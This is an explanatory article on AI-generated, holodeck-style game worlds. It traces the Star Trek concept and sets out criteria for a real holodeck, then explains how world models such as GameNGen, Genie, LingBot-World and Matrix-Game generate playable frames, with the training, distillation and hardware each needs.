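# Holodeck-style generated games and worlds: how they work, how far they have come, and their effects on work, culture and minds

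## What would count as a holodeck-style generated world?

A generated world is an interactive environment whose content an AI system produces on request or during play. In an ordinary video game, people make that content beforehand. The most ambitious version would let a person name any place, walk into it and talk to whoever lives there. The usual example is the holodeck, a fictional room in the television franchise *Star Trek*. Real systems now do a small part of this on a screen. Their progress has raised worries that game developers will lose work, that games will become more alike, and that people will be harmed in generated worlds that suit them too well.

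### The room in *Star Trek*

On the starship *Enterprise* the holodeck is a bare room with a yellow grid on its walls. A crew member picks a stored program or describes aloud what should appear, and the computer replaces the grid with a forest, a ship at sea or a city street, with inhabitants. SlashFilm's *How Does Star Trek's Holodeck Actually Work?* explains that the crew see projected light and touch force fields. A replicator, which also makes the ship's food, supplies some small objects as real matter, so a snowball can leave a shirt wet. A kind of treadmill made of force fields keeps walkers in place while the scenery moves past them, so a room about twenty feet square can seem to hold miles of open country. From the 1988 episode "The Big Goodbye" onwards, the crew also enter detective novels in costume and talk with the characters. Human authors, called "holonovelists" in the series,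 write some of these programs, and the computer improvises others from a user's description.

The word "holodeck" dates from 1987, according to its entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which also lists a 1974 cartoon episode with a similar "Rec Room", but the idea is older. Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950) has a nursery that reproduces any place one imagines. In 1965 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an "ultimate display" as "a room within which the computer can control the existence of matter" (quoted in a 2013 blog post, *Inspiration for the Holodeck*). The holographer Gene Dolgoff claims he suggested the holodeck to Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, in 1973. An interview on the franchise's official site, *Meet The Man Behind The Holodeck, Part 2*, calls that contribution universally accepted, though Roddenberry never quite acknowledged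 it in public.

Janet Murray, then a researcher at MIT, brought the holodeck into writing about interactive media with *Hamlet on the Holodeck*, published in July 1997, which Kirkus Reviews called "provocative yet cautious". Murray saw the holodeck as above all a medium for stories, "a universal fantasy machine, open to individual programming" (quoted in Leggatt, 2025, *Hollow Pursuits*). Murray also asked whether such a machine would carry on the tradition of Shakespeare and Charlotte Brontë or become an "addictive sensation machine". *Star Trek* had already shown the second possibility in the 1990 episode that gives Leggatt's article its title. In it, a shy engineer named Reginald Barclay neglects the ship for a holodeck where he humiliates his superiors and a copy of a colleague adores him. Leggatt finds Barclay's use of the holodeck closer to present-day virtual reality gaming than the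 detective novels are, and faults the episode for shaming him. Twenty years after the book, Murray was tempted to cut the new preface to three words, "I was right!", according to Margini (2017) in *Janet Murray Revisits "Hamlet on the Holodeck"*.

Engineers and companies also adopted the idea of the holodeck. In 2014 Kill Screen, a games magazine, called it "a sort of platonic ideal" for virtual reality. Odyssey's launch announcement, *AI video you can both watch and interact with in real-time* (2025), called its steerable stream of AI-made video "an early version of the Holodeck". The Decoder, a news site, reported that the stream stayed consistent for about two and a half minutes and that users could not yet freely look up or down. Because the word "holodeck" covers both this stream and a detective novel that people can walk into, it is little use as a measure until it is broken down into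 specific criteria.

### Eight tests

The fictional room does at least eight separate things, and a real system can manage some of them without the others.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Response in real time | The view changes after each action with no delay that bothers the player. |
| Places that persist | A player who leaves a house and comes back an hour later finds the same house, including the window they broke. |
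| Rules and consequences | The same action in the same circumstances has the same kind of result, and the result stays in force. |
| Characters | The inhabitants hold a conversation, pursue aims of their own and remember how the player treated them. |
| A story that holds together | Events in the third hour follow from events in the first, whatever the player chose in between. |
| Several people at once | Two players on opposite sides of a door both see it open, at the same moment. |
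| Engagement of the senses | The player sees and hears the place on every side and can feel what they touch. |
| Creation on request at a bearable price | Someone with no training describes a place and can enter it at once, for about what other entertainment costs. |

Most of these demands come up whenever researchers ask what a video model would need to replace ordinary game software. *Position* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues for that replacement and lists what is still missing: play that lasts for hours, memory for what players have built, physical rules that a designer can tune, characters that reason, agreement between several players, and goals and rewards. The list omits touch and surroundings on every side, which come from the holodeck, as does the idea of an hourly price. A bar owner in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* rents out holodecks by the hour, and The Decoder's report on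 Odyssey put the real equivalent in 2025 at one to two dollars per user-hour.

"Real time" involves two kinds of delay. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the delay before the player sees any response from the delay before an action has its outcome. The first should be as short as possible, because it determines how responsive the game feels, while the second should be the right length for the action. The view must turn as soon as the player's head does, but a sword blow that lands instantly looks wrong. Li and colleagues observe that existing work on world models treats every delay as something to reduce.

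An ordinary online game already passes several of the tests. It responds quickly, preserves its places, enforces its rules and holds many players at once, but it cannot make a new place on request. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Users create a world and change it live in plain language, with sound and characters that speak. But the product page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, warns that objects and visual details can drift, and describes complex interactions between users and several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. Both spans are far shorter than an evening's play. The hard part is combining creation on request with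 the established strengths of online games in one system.

### What happens when a player opens a door

How a world is built largely determines which tests it passes easily. The differences show even in a small event, such as a player walking up to a closed door and pressing the key that opens it.

In a conventional game, the player's input goes to the game engine, the software that stores the state of the game, applies its rules and draws the picture. Li and colleagues describe this as a loop from action to state to image. The engine first checks whether the door is locked and whether the player carries the right key, then records the door as open, and only then draws it swinging back. (Their own example is a fight in *Black Myth: Wukong*, where the engine checks the player's stamina and the boss's position before it decides whether a blow does damage.) The key in the player's pocket is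 an example of hidden state, a fact the game must keep even though it isn't shown on the screen. The room behind the door already exists because artists built it, and every player finds the same one.

A procedurally generated game keeps the engine, but rules written by programmers do part of the artists' work. When the player opens a door, a routine picks a floor plan, adds furniture and perhaps a monster at random, and checks that nothing blocks the exit. Yu and colleagues cite the endless worlds of *No Man's Sky* as the familiar example. Such rules can produce an enormous number of rooms, and a game that saves the random number it started from can rebuild any of them later. But the rooms contain only the kinds of things the programmers planned for, so a player who asks for an aquarium won't get one unless someone wrote a rule for aquariums.

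The two AI routes remove that limit in different ways. The frame-by-frame route replaces the engine with a world model and generates the world as video frames that respond to the player. A world model predicts how an environment will look or change next, given what came before and what the user does. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the development of Genie, says it predicts what happens next in a place as someone acts in it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The same interview credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term.

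The term "world model" has no universally accepted definition, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), which noted that people apply it even to video generators that take no account of a user's actions. *Dream machine* (2026) uses the term for a system that turns a prompt into a three-dimensional scene one can walk around. For a game, the response to actions is what matters, because without it the player can only watch.

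A frame-by-frame model generates each new picture from the recent frames and the player's key press, an arrangement called action conditioning. When the player presses the key to open a door, the model produces a picture in which the door has moved a little, because doors in its training footage tended to move after such a press. It then repeats the process for the next frame. Behind the door it generates something plausible, perhaps a passage if the building looks like a castle or a kitchen if it looks like a house, though something less expected, such as an aquarium, is also possible. The model does not look up whether the door is locked. In the simplest systems, the frames are the only record that the door is open or that it ever had a lock.

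Most such models work on latents rather than pixels. Latents are compressed numerical versions of frames, which a decoder turns back into pictures. The video model in *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses one latent for every four frames. Going by the dimensions in the paper, that means about 78,000 numbers instead of nearly five million. To make a latent, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, until what remains decodes into, say, a door standing ajar. Such models have commonly needed dozens of steps, but Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to need only one or two.

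Generation is also autoregressive, meaning the model makes new frames from frames it has already made, in this case four at a time. The past frames it can use are its context window, which in *Matrix-Game 4.0* consists of the latest 80 frames and a handful of stored reference images. At 60 frames a second, 80 frames cover only a second and a third, so they no longer include the moment when the player opened a door two minutes ago.

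The scene-and-code route keeps the game engine and uses AI to create the content that people would otherwise make for it. When asked for a house, the system produces 3D models of the door and the room behind it and a script for the lock, and the engine runs them like any other content. The 3D scene may consist of meshes (surfaces made of small polygons) or Gaussian splats (clouds of millions of tiny semi-transparent ellipsoids that a computer can draw from any angle). *Code World Model* (2026) counts both among the usual outputs of 3D generators. Splats provide the scene's appearance, but making a door open still requires code.

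With this approach, as in procedural generation, an engine ends up storing the facts about the world. But an AI system can write the rules for an aquarium after the player asks for one, whereas a programmer must think of aquariums before the game ships. People can also inspect the resulting code. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (2026) points out that interactive video models react to actions but typically expose no explicit state, scripts or collision rules. Someone can trace a stuck door to a faulty line in a script, but can't do the same when a door in a video stream turns into a bookcase.

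A system can also combine these routes, as *Matrix-Game 4.0* does. Its engine applies the rules and draws a crude version of the scene in plain blocks, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits programs) supplies the game's contents, and a video model paints over the blocks frame by frame. In an example from the paper's roadmap, a player opens a door with nothing defined behind it. The coding agent invents "a storage room with a locked iron chest in the corner" and registers it with the engine, which then tracks the chest and determines whether it opens. The games the paper demonstrates are shooters and driving games, each with a separately trained video model.

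## How does a model generate a playable world frame by frame?

In the pure form of the frame-by-frame approach, a game is one calculation that a computer repeats many times a second. GameNGen, a model that imitates the 1993 shooter *Doom*, is a convenient example because *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions of nearly every part.

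### One step of play

Suppose a player is standing in a corridor and presses the key that turns the view left. The model starts from the last 64 frames and 64 key presses, a little over three seconds of play. It keeps each frame as a latent, a compressed version that an encoder makes by replacing every square of eight by eight pixels with four numbers. This shrinks a frame of 320 by 256 pixels from about 246,000 color values to 5,120 numbers.

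The key press also has to become numbers. GameNGen began as Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Valevski and colleagues replaced the text input with the sequence of key presses, representing each key as a learned list of numbers.

To make the next frame, the model fills a latent with random noise, lines it up with the 64 past latents, and removes the noise in four steps. At each step, the network uses the history and the keys to estimate which part of the latent is noise, and removes some of it. After the fourth step, the latent represents the same corridor shifted a little to the right, as it would look to someone turning left.

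A decoder turns this latent into pixels for the player's screen. The latent then joins the history, and the oldest one drops out. On one of Google's TPU-v5 chips, each of the four cleaning steps takes ten milliseconds and decoding takes another ten, so each frame takes 50 milliseconds and the player gets 20 frames a second. The decoded pixels never go back into the model, so Valevski and colleagues could retrain the decoder, which had been distorting small details such as the status bar, without affecting how the game continued.

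### What the model learns to predict

The same loop can be written as a formula. This version comes from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, which describes LingBot-World 2.0, an open model from the company Robbyant:

$$p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, $x_{1:T}$ is a whole session of $T$ frames, and $a_t$ is the player's input at frame $t$. The symbol $x_{<t}$ means all frames before the current one, and $a_{\le t}$ means all inputs up to and including the current one. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network assigns with those parameters. The sign $\prod$ means "multiply together". For a session of three frames, the formula multiplies the probability of the first frame, the probability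 of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given the first two, each also given the player's inputs so far.

The subscript $\le t$ is what makes the formula describe a game. An ordinary video generator can produce all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip can influence its beginning. In a game the player hasn't yet pressed the keys that will decide the end. (In practice $x_{<t}$ doesn't reach back to the start either, because the context window cuts it off, after 64 frames in GameNGen's case.)

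Training has to find parameters that make these predictions good. Gao and colleagues use flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in GameNGen. They take the latent of a frame $x_i$ from recorded footage and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_i^t = (1-t)\,x_i + t\,\epsilon$$

In this formula $i$ numbers the frames and $t$ is the noise level, which the training program picks at random between 0 (a clean frame) and 1 (pure noise). The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution. The network must then work out the direction that leads from the clean frame to the noise, and the loss measures how far off it is:

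$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_i^t,\, t,\, c_i) - (\epsilon - x_i) \big\|^2$$

The network outputs $v_\theta$, and the correct output is $\epsilon - x_i$. Its inputs are the noisy latent $x_i^t$, the noise level $t$ and the context $c_i$, which contains the earlier frames and the camera positions and text prompts so far. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over footage, frames, noise levels and noise samples.

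For example, if a single number has a clean value of 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the mixture at $t = 0.5$ is 0.6, and the network should predict 0.8, the noise minus the clean value. Moving from $t = 0.5$ back to $t = 0$ then means subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6, which recovers the clean value of 0.2. During play there is no clean value to start from, so the model begins with pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows its own predictions back to $t = 0$.

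The model usually needs several steps to remove the noise from a frame, because the earlier frames and the player's inputs seldom determine exactly what comes next. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) shows this in the Atari game *Boxing*. Its model, DIAMOND, received the inputs that moved the white boxer, while the black boxer moved unpredictably. When DIAMOND removed all the noise in one step, the white boxer was sharp, but the black boxer was a blurred average of the positions he might have moved to. This happens because DIAMOND is trained to minimize squared error, and when several outcomes are possible, their average has the lowest expected error. With more steps, DIAMOND generated the black boxer in a single position.

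In training, the earlier frames a model works from are usually real footage, but in play they are its own output, including its mistakes, which leads to drift.

### How a key press gets its meaning

The model learns to link the left arrow to a leftward turn from its training footage, not from these formulas, so developers need video that pairs each frame with the action that led to it.

The most direct source of training data is recorded play. Valevski and colleagues could not collect enough human play, so they trained a software agent to play *Doom* and recorded it from its first random key presses to the end of its training. They rewarded the agent for varied, humanlike play, not just high scores, and trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from the recordings. A second model, trained for comparison on purely random play, did almost as well near the start of a level but much worse farther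 in, at middle distances that a random player seldom reaches. After three seconds of generation at those distances, its frames scored 16.5 decibels for similarity to the real game, compared with 20.2 for the model trained on the agent's play. Alonso and colleagues instead used 87 hours of human play from online matches on a single map of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*.

A model trained like this learns what tends to follow a key press, which can differ from what the key does. *Counter-Strike* players rarely press "jump" several times in mid-air, so DIAMOND had few examples of the game ignoring the key, and it lets a player jump again without landing. GameNGen's agent usually fired when enemies were near, so a person who keeps firing in an empty room may cause an enemy to appear.

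Game engines can also produce footage with exact labels. For *Matrix-Game 2.0*, a 2025 forerunner of the hybrid system *Matrix-Game 4.0*, software agents roamed worlds built in Unreal Engine while a program logged every key press and camera movement. *Playable World Models*, a set of technical notes on recent systems, adds that *Matrix-Game 2.0*'s developers used plug-ins to record driving in *Grand Theft Auto V* along with the keyboard and mouse input. The Unreal footage, *Minecraft* footage and other material came to about 800 hours of labeled video, not counting the driving.

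Ordinary video doesn't record key presses, but software can often estimate the camera's position and direction in each frame. According to the same notes, the first LingBot-World (January 2026) labeled footage this way, and Yume 1.5 (December 2025) translated the camera's path in walking videos into the W, A, S and D keys that players use to move. This works for walking and looking around, but a camera path gives little indication of whether someone drew a sword, and Gao and colleagues still rely on games and engines for actions such as attacking, driving and flying.

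*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels. During training, one network receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change as one of eight codes. A second network reconstructs the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The code is the only information about the next frame that passes from the first network to the second, so the two networks perform best when it captures the most important change. In a platform game, where a figure runs and jumps across the screen, that change is often the figure's action. Bruce and colleagues call the codes latent actions.

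For play, Bruce and colleagues discard both networks and keep only the table of eight codes, and the player picks one by number. Since nobody labeled the codes, a new player has to try them out, much like learning the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. But a code that makes the figure jump in one world does so in others. To test whether the codes correspond to real actions, Bruce and colleagues used them to label videos of an expert playing *CoinRun*, a simple platform game, and trained an agent to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples to translate codes into real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's key presses.

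### From a dream of *Doom* to Genie 3

World models began as training grounds for software agents. For the 2018 paper *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a *Doom* scenario where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They compressed each frame to 64 numbers and trained a second network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. Then they trained an agent entirely inside these predictions, which they called a dream, and moved it to the real game. It survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

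Agents could also exploit flaws in the dream. One early agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. When the predictions were less random, agents survived for 2,086 steps in the dream but only 193 in the game, where an agent pressing keys at random lasted slightly longer. Ha and Schmidhuber got better results by making the dream more random, and so harder to exploit. They also put a car-racing version online in which readers could take over the steering, an early case of a person playing inside a learned model.

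Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN*, aimed to replace the game itself with a model. GameGAN learned *Pac-Man* from frames and key presses, without access to the game's code, well enough for a person to play it. One network was trained to generate frames, while others were trained to distinguish them from real ones. One of these checked whether two successive frames fitted the key pressed between them, so the generating network could pass that check only by producing frames that matched the key press. GameGAN also separated the background from the moving figures, so Kim and colleagues could change one and keep the other, for example by having Mario run around the room from *Doom*.

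Both of these systems imitated games that already existed. Genie, which Google DeepMind presented in February 2024, could turn a picture outside its training data, such as a child's sketch or a photograph, into a playable scene. Its latent actions made it possible to train on hundreds of platform games, using 30,000 hours of internet video. Genie had 11 billion parameters, but it produced only about one frame a second and could use only 16 past frames.

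DIAMOND followed in May 2024 and used diffusion to keep details that earlier models lost when they compressed each frame into a small set of discrete symbols. In one such model's version of *Asterix*, an enemy turned into a reward and back again from frame to frame, a serious fault because the player has to tell the two apart. Alonso and colleagues found no such flicker in DIAMOND. Agents trained inside it, with about two hours' worth of real play per game, reached an average score of 1.46 across 26 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. A few very high scores raise that average. The agents beat the human score on 11 games, and the average of the middle half of scores was 0.64. For *Counter-Strike*, Alonso and colleagues enlarged the model to 381 million parameters and trained it for 12 days on a single consumer graphics card. It ran at ten frames a second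 on a slightly older card.

GameNGen, from August 2024, combined diffusion with much more data and computing power. Valevski and colleagues showed ten people short clips of the model next to clips of the real *Doom* and asked them to pick the real one. The raters were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. In another 150 comparisons, with three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right exactly half the time. This is good evidence that GameNGen looks and moves like *Doom* for a few seconds at a time, even late in a session, but much weaker evidence that it plays like *Doom*, since the raters only watched. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the model's weak spots, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play. GameNGen also offers no easy way to make a new game.

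In October 2024, the companies Decart and Etched let the public try the method with *Oasis*, which imitates a *Minecraft*-like world without a game engine. Users can walk, jump, pick up items and break blocks. *No Game Engine Required*, a news article on the release, describes a web demo running at 20 frames a second at a resolution of 360 by 360 pixels. This was about as fast as GameNGen, in a game built around changing the landscape.

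Genie 2, announced that December, combined approaches from the previous year. Like the first Genie, it can start from any image, but its worlds are three-dimensional, and it uses diffusion and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. To follow those controls more closely, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique called guidance: the model predicts the next frame both with and without the player's action, and exaggerates the difference. Valevski and colleagues had tried this for key presses in *Doom* and found no benefit. In one demonstration, a software agent in a generated forest received instructions to open a red or a blue door, and controlled its character with the keyboard and mouse while Genie 2 drew the result. Most of the worlds shown lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the longest lasted a minute. They came from a version too slow for live play, though a faster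 version ran in real time with poorer pictures. The announcement also shows some failures, including a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

Genie 3, announced on August 5, 2025, made this kind of world playable at good quality. It ran at 24 frames a second in 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), with sessions of a few minutes and visual memory reaching back up to a minute (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Trees beside a building stay the same after they leave the view and return, although the model stores no 3D map of the scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe this consistency as emergent, meaning it arose from training without anyone building it in. Characters could still do only a few things, and text on signs was often legible only if the player's description had included it.

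### Changing the world with a sentence

Genie 3 also introduced what Parker-Holder and Fruchter call promptable world events. A player can type a request mid-session to make rain start or a new character appear. Their announcement doesn't explain how the model does this. Robbyant released LingBot-World 2.0 in July 2026 along with its design, which shows one way to do it.

Like its predecessors, LingBot-World 2.0 learns from several kinds of footage. First-person recordings show people handling real objects, games and Unreal Engine scenes come with exact records of actions, and web videos add variety. Software cuts long videos into single shots and throws out those with poor picture quality, too much on-screen text or other technical faults. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, then sorts the remaining shots by viewpoint and activity.

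The captions matter most for changes during play. Video collections usually have one caption per clip. From a caption like "an archer crosses a bridge and a storm breaks", the model can learn that such captions go with storms, but not that a storm should break when a player asks for one. To teach this timing, Gao and colleagues divide each clip into short chunks and caption each one separately. They track movement, interactions and surroundings independently, so that a change in the weather isn't confused with a change in what the archer is doing. If there is a log of the player's actions, they use it to help find actions too brief to show up in sampled frames. They also remove words that reveal what happens later. For each frame during training, the model can use a description of the background and the captions for the current and earlier chunks, but never later ones.

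To start a storm during play, the system only has to supply a new caption. A player can assign "an incoming storm" to a number key. Pressing the key adds the phrase to the input for the next chunk, and the model generates the most plausible continuation of the recent frames in which a storm arrives. The coastline doesn't vanish when the clouds appear because those frames are still in the history. Other keys trigger events that a vision-language model has proposed for the current scene, such as a sword stroke or nightfall.

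LingBot-World 2.0 receives events such as an archer's shot as text, but it receives movement as geometry. Pressing the keys for walking or looking moves an imaginary camera. For every pixel, six numbers describe the line of sight from the camera through that pixel: three give its direction and three fix where it lies in space. (Mathematicians call these Plücker coordinates.) Turning left swings all the lines at once, which gives the model far more precise information than the words "turn left" could. Yume 1.5 uses text for both events and key presses, but encodes the two descriptions separately so that it can compute each key's encoding once and reuse it.

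When Gao and colleagues trained the model to continue from real footage, it relied increasingly on the history as that history grew longer, instead of learning to predict, and the pictures got worse. They countered this by mixing in a second kind of training, in which all the frames of a clip can influence one another and a single caption describes the whole clip, as in an ordinary video generator. The resulting model still needed too many denoising steps per frame for live play, so they distilled it into one that needs only a few.

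## Can generated worlds run fast enough and cheaply enough to play?

A world model has to produce each picture quickly enough that the player doesn't notice a delay, and someone has to pay for the computing. The fastest systems now match the frame rates of ordinary games, but they tend to respond more slowly. At list price, an hour of Genie 4 would cost hundreds of dollars.

### Frame rate and response time

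Frame rate is the number of pictures shown each second. At 24 frames a second, the traditional rate of cinema film, a system has about 42 milliseconds for each picture. At 60, a common target for games, it has about 17, and at 90, a common rate for virtual reality headsets, about 11. Response time is the delay between a key press and the first picture that shows its effect, and it can be long even when the frame rate is high.

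Many world models make frames in chunks, and a key press can affect only a chunk the model has not yet started. Suppose a model makes 12 frames at a time, plays them at 24 frames a second and only just keeps up, so that each chunk takes half a second to make. If a player presses a key just after the model has started a chunk, the key press waits half a second for that chunk to finish and another half second for the next one. The view turns a full second after the key press, although the picture never stutters. With chunks of four frames, the longest wait falls to a third of a second.

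Distance adds to the delay, and a faster model can't reduce that part. If the model runs in a data center, the key press has to travel there, and the server has to compress the new picture and send it back.

GameNGen, the imitation of *Doom*, avoids the first problem by making one frame at a time, each in 50 milliseconds. But its frames have less than a tenth as many pixels as a 720p picture. Genie 3 makes sharper frames slightly faster, yet Google's help page for the public version, *Get started with Project Genie*, lists slow controls as a known problem.

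### Fewer steps for each frame

Removing noise takes up much of the time needed to generate each frame. At GameNGen's ten milliseconds a step, a model that needed 50 steps would spend half a second on every frame. Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a fast network, the student, to match a slow one, the teacher. For LingBot-World 2.0, Gao and colleagues combine two forms of distillation.

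The first, consistency distillation, uses the path that the teacher follows from pure noise to a finished frame. Every point on a path leads to the same frame, so a student that could tell the endpoint from any point would need only one jump. In training, the program takes a noisy latent and lets the teacher remove a little of the noise. The student guesses the finished frame from the noisier version, a slightly older copy of the student guesses it from the cleaner version, and the loss measures how far apart the guesses are:

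$$\mathcal{L}_{CD} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(g,\, g^-)\big], \qquad g = G_\theta(x_i^t,\, t,\, c), \qquad g^- = G_{\theta^-}(\tilde{x}_i^{\,u},\, u,\, c)$$

As before, $x_i^t$ is frame $i$ at noise level $t$, and $c$ is the context. The latent $\tilde{x}_i^{\,u}$ is the slightly cleaner version that the teacher produces at the lower noise level $u$. The student, $G_\theta$, produces the guess $g$, its older copy produces the guess $g^-$, and $d$ measures distance. The older copy's parameters, $\theta^-$, are a running average of the student's, which keeps the target from changing abruptly.

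In the earlier example, a number has a clean value of 0.2 and noise of 1.0. The mixture is 0.6 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.52 at $t = 0.4$, and the right answer is 0.2 in both cases. If the guesses are 0.30 and 0.24, training pulls the first toward the second. But a student that always answered zero would also give matching guesses. Consistency models rule this out by requiring the student to return its input unchanged when no noise is left. Its answers are therefore correct at the clean end of the path, and training spreads them toward the noisy end.

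A student with so few steps can still lose picture quality, and its errors can build up over a long session. Gao and colleagues therefore add distribution matching distillation, which does not require the student to follow the teacher's paths. It requires only that the student's frames, taken together, have the same statistical distribution as real ones. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the student's parameters, is:

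$$\nabla_\theta D = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\mathrm{fake}} - s_{\mathrm{real}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the average, over noise levels $t$, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta,t} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{data},t})$. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the distribution of the student's frames, $p_{\theta,t}$, with that of real frames, $p_{\mathrm{data},t}$, after the program has added noise to both. On the right, $\hat{x}_i$ is a frame the student has made.

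The two $s$ terms are scores, both calculated after adding noise to that frame. A score is the direction of change that would make a noisy frame more probable, either among real frames ($s_{\mathrm{real}}$) or among the student's own ($s_{\mathrm{fake}}$). The teacher computes $s_{\mathrm{real}}$. A third network, the critic, computes $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$ and keeps training on the student's latest output. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which reverses the subtraction, so each frame shifts toward what is common in real footage and away from what is common only in the student's output. The last factor, $\partial \hat{x}_i / \partial \theta$, converts that shift into changes to the parameters.

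Suppose one number in the latent averages 0.2 in real frames and 0.5 in the student's frames, and both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each score is then that distribution's average minus the current value. At 0.5, the real score is −0.3 and the student's is 0, so training lowers the number. Once the two averages match, the scores cancel and training stops shifting the number.

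This also helps with the blurred boxer that DIAMOND produced when it removed all the noise in one step. A blur between several positions rarely appears in real footage, so the method trains the student to show just one position. However, this form of the divergence penalizes implausible frames more than the omission of plausible ones, so a student's output can be sharper but less varied than its teacher's.

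In *Matrix-Game 3.0*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of gradient for an earlier member of the Matrix-Game family. The teacher, student and critic all start as copies of one model. Both groups apply the gradient to long stretches of the student's own output, which also reduces drift.

### Less work in each step

Much of the remaining work is attention, the part of the network that relates each patch of a new frame to patches of earlier ones. For every earlier patch, the network computes a key, which determines how strongly other patches draw on it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Finished frames no longer change, so a program can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them at every step of every new frame. This is called key-value caching. The cache grows with the history, so Gao and colleagues reduce the amount the model has to process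 by keeping only the entries that matter most for the player's current input.

Caching the keys and values of past frames works only if those frames don't depend on later ones. Matrix-Game 3.0 processes past and new frames together, and each influences the other, so the keys and values of past frames change at every step and can't simply be reused.

Quantization stores numbers less precisely so that chips can process them faster. For example, on an 8-bit scale from −1 to 1, which has about 250 levels, a parameter of 0.460 becomes 0.457. Wang and colleagues quantize certain layers in the attention part of their model and leave the rest at full precision. Without quantization, their frame rate falls from about 40 to 27.4 frames per second.

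Once generation is fast, decoding can limit the frame rate. The original decoder for Matrix-Game 3.0 took 0.76 seconds to turn latents into 17 frames at 720p, or about 22 frames a second. Wang and colleagues trained a version with three quarters of the decoder removed. It did the same job in 0.13 seconds, but its output's similarity to the original video fell from 33.8 to 31.1 decibels. With the full-size decoder, the whole system ran at 25.8 frames a second.

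Matrix-Game 3.0 got its largest speed gain outside the video model, from a faster way to look up old frames. To keep places consistent, it finds frames that show the part of the world now in view. The exact method calculates how much two cameras' fields of view overlap in space. The faster method runs on the graphics chip and estimates the overlap by checking what share of sample points fall inside it. With the exact method, the frame rate drops to 6.6 frames per second, and the search takes longer as the history grows.

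Several chips can share the work in two ways. They can split the calculation for one chunk, which finishes it sooner and improves both frame rate and response time. They can also handle different stages, with one chip decoding a chunk while others generate the next. This raises the frame rate, but each chunk still takes as long as before. Gao and colleagues do both, and also send frames to the player as soon as they are decoded instead of waiting for the whole chunk.

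### Three systems and the hardware they need

Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both aimed for high resolution and spread the work over several chips. In *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy (2026) aimed for a model that runs on one gaming PC. Their self-funded laboratory in Kazakhstan adapted existing open models with 64 hours of selected video.

| System | Picture | Parameters | Hardware |
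|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 720p, up to 40 frames a second | 5 billion | Eight graphics chips for the video model and one for decoding |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 720p, 60 frames a second | 14 billion | Several graphics chips (a version with 1.3 billion parameters runs on one) |
| DreamForge-World 0.1 | 480p, 14 to 15 frames a second | 1.3 billion in the underlying video model | One RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card |

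LingBot-World 2.0 has the highest frame rate in the table, but its world model makes only some of the 60 frames per second. After decoding, a smaller network called a refiner enlarges and sharpens these frames, then adds others between them. If the refiner doubled the frame rate, for instance, the world model would make 30 frames a second. The added frames make motion smoother but show no new response to the controls. They also add delay, because the refiner can't make a frame between two others until the later one exists, though Gao and colleagues describe this delay as limited.

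Matrix-Game 3.0 generates video in chunks of ten latents. Each latent covers four frames, so a chunk lasts about a second at 40 frames a second. By the arithmetic above, a key press could take a second or more to show its effect, even if every frame arrives on time.

Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy measured their frame rate across the whole system, including decoding and streaming. With 16-bit numbers and the standard decoder, the RTX 4090 produced about 10 frames a second and needed 9 gigabytes of memory. With 8-bit numbers and a lighter decoder, it produced 14 to 15 frames a second and needed 4 gigabytes. An H100, a far more expensive data-center chip, reached only about 19 frames a second. They acknowledge that the controls still respond more slowly than in a conventional game.

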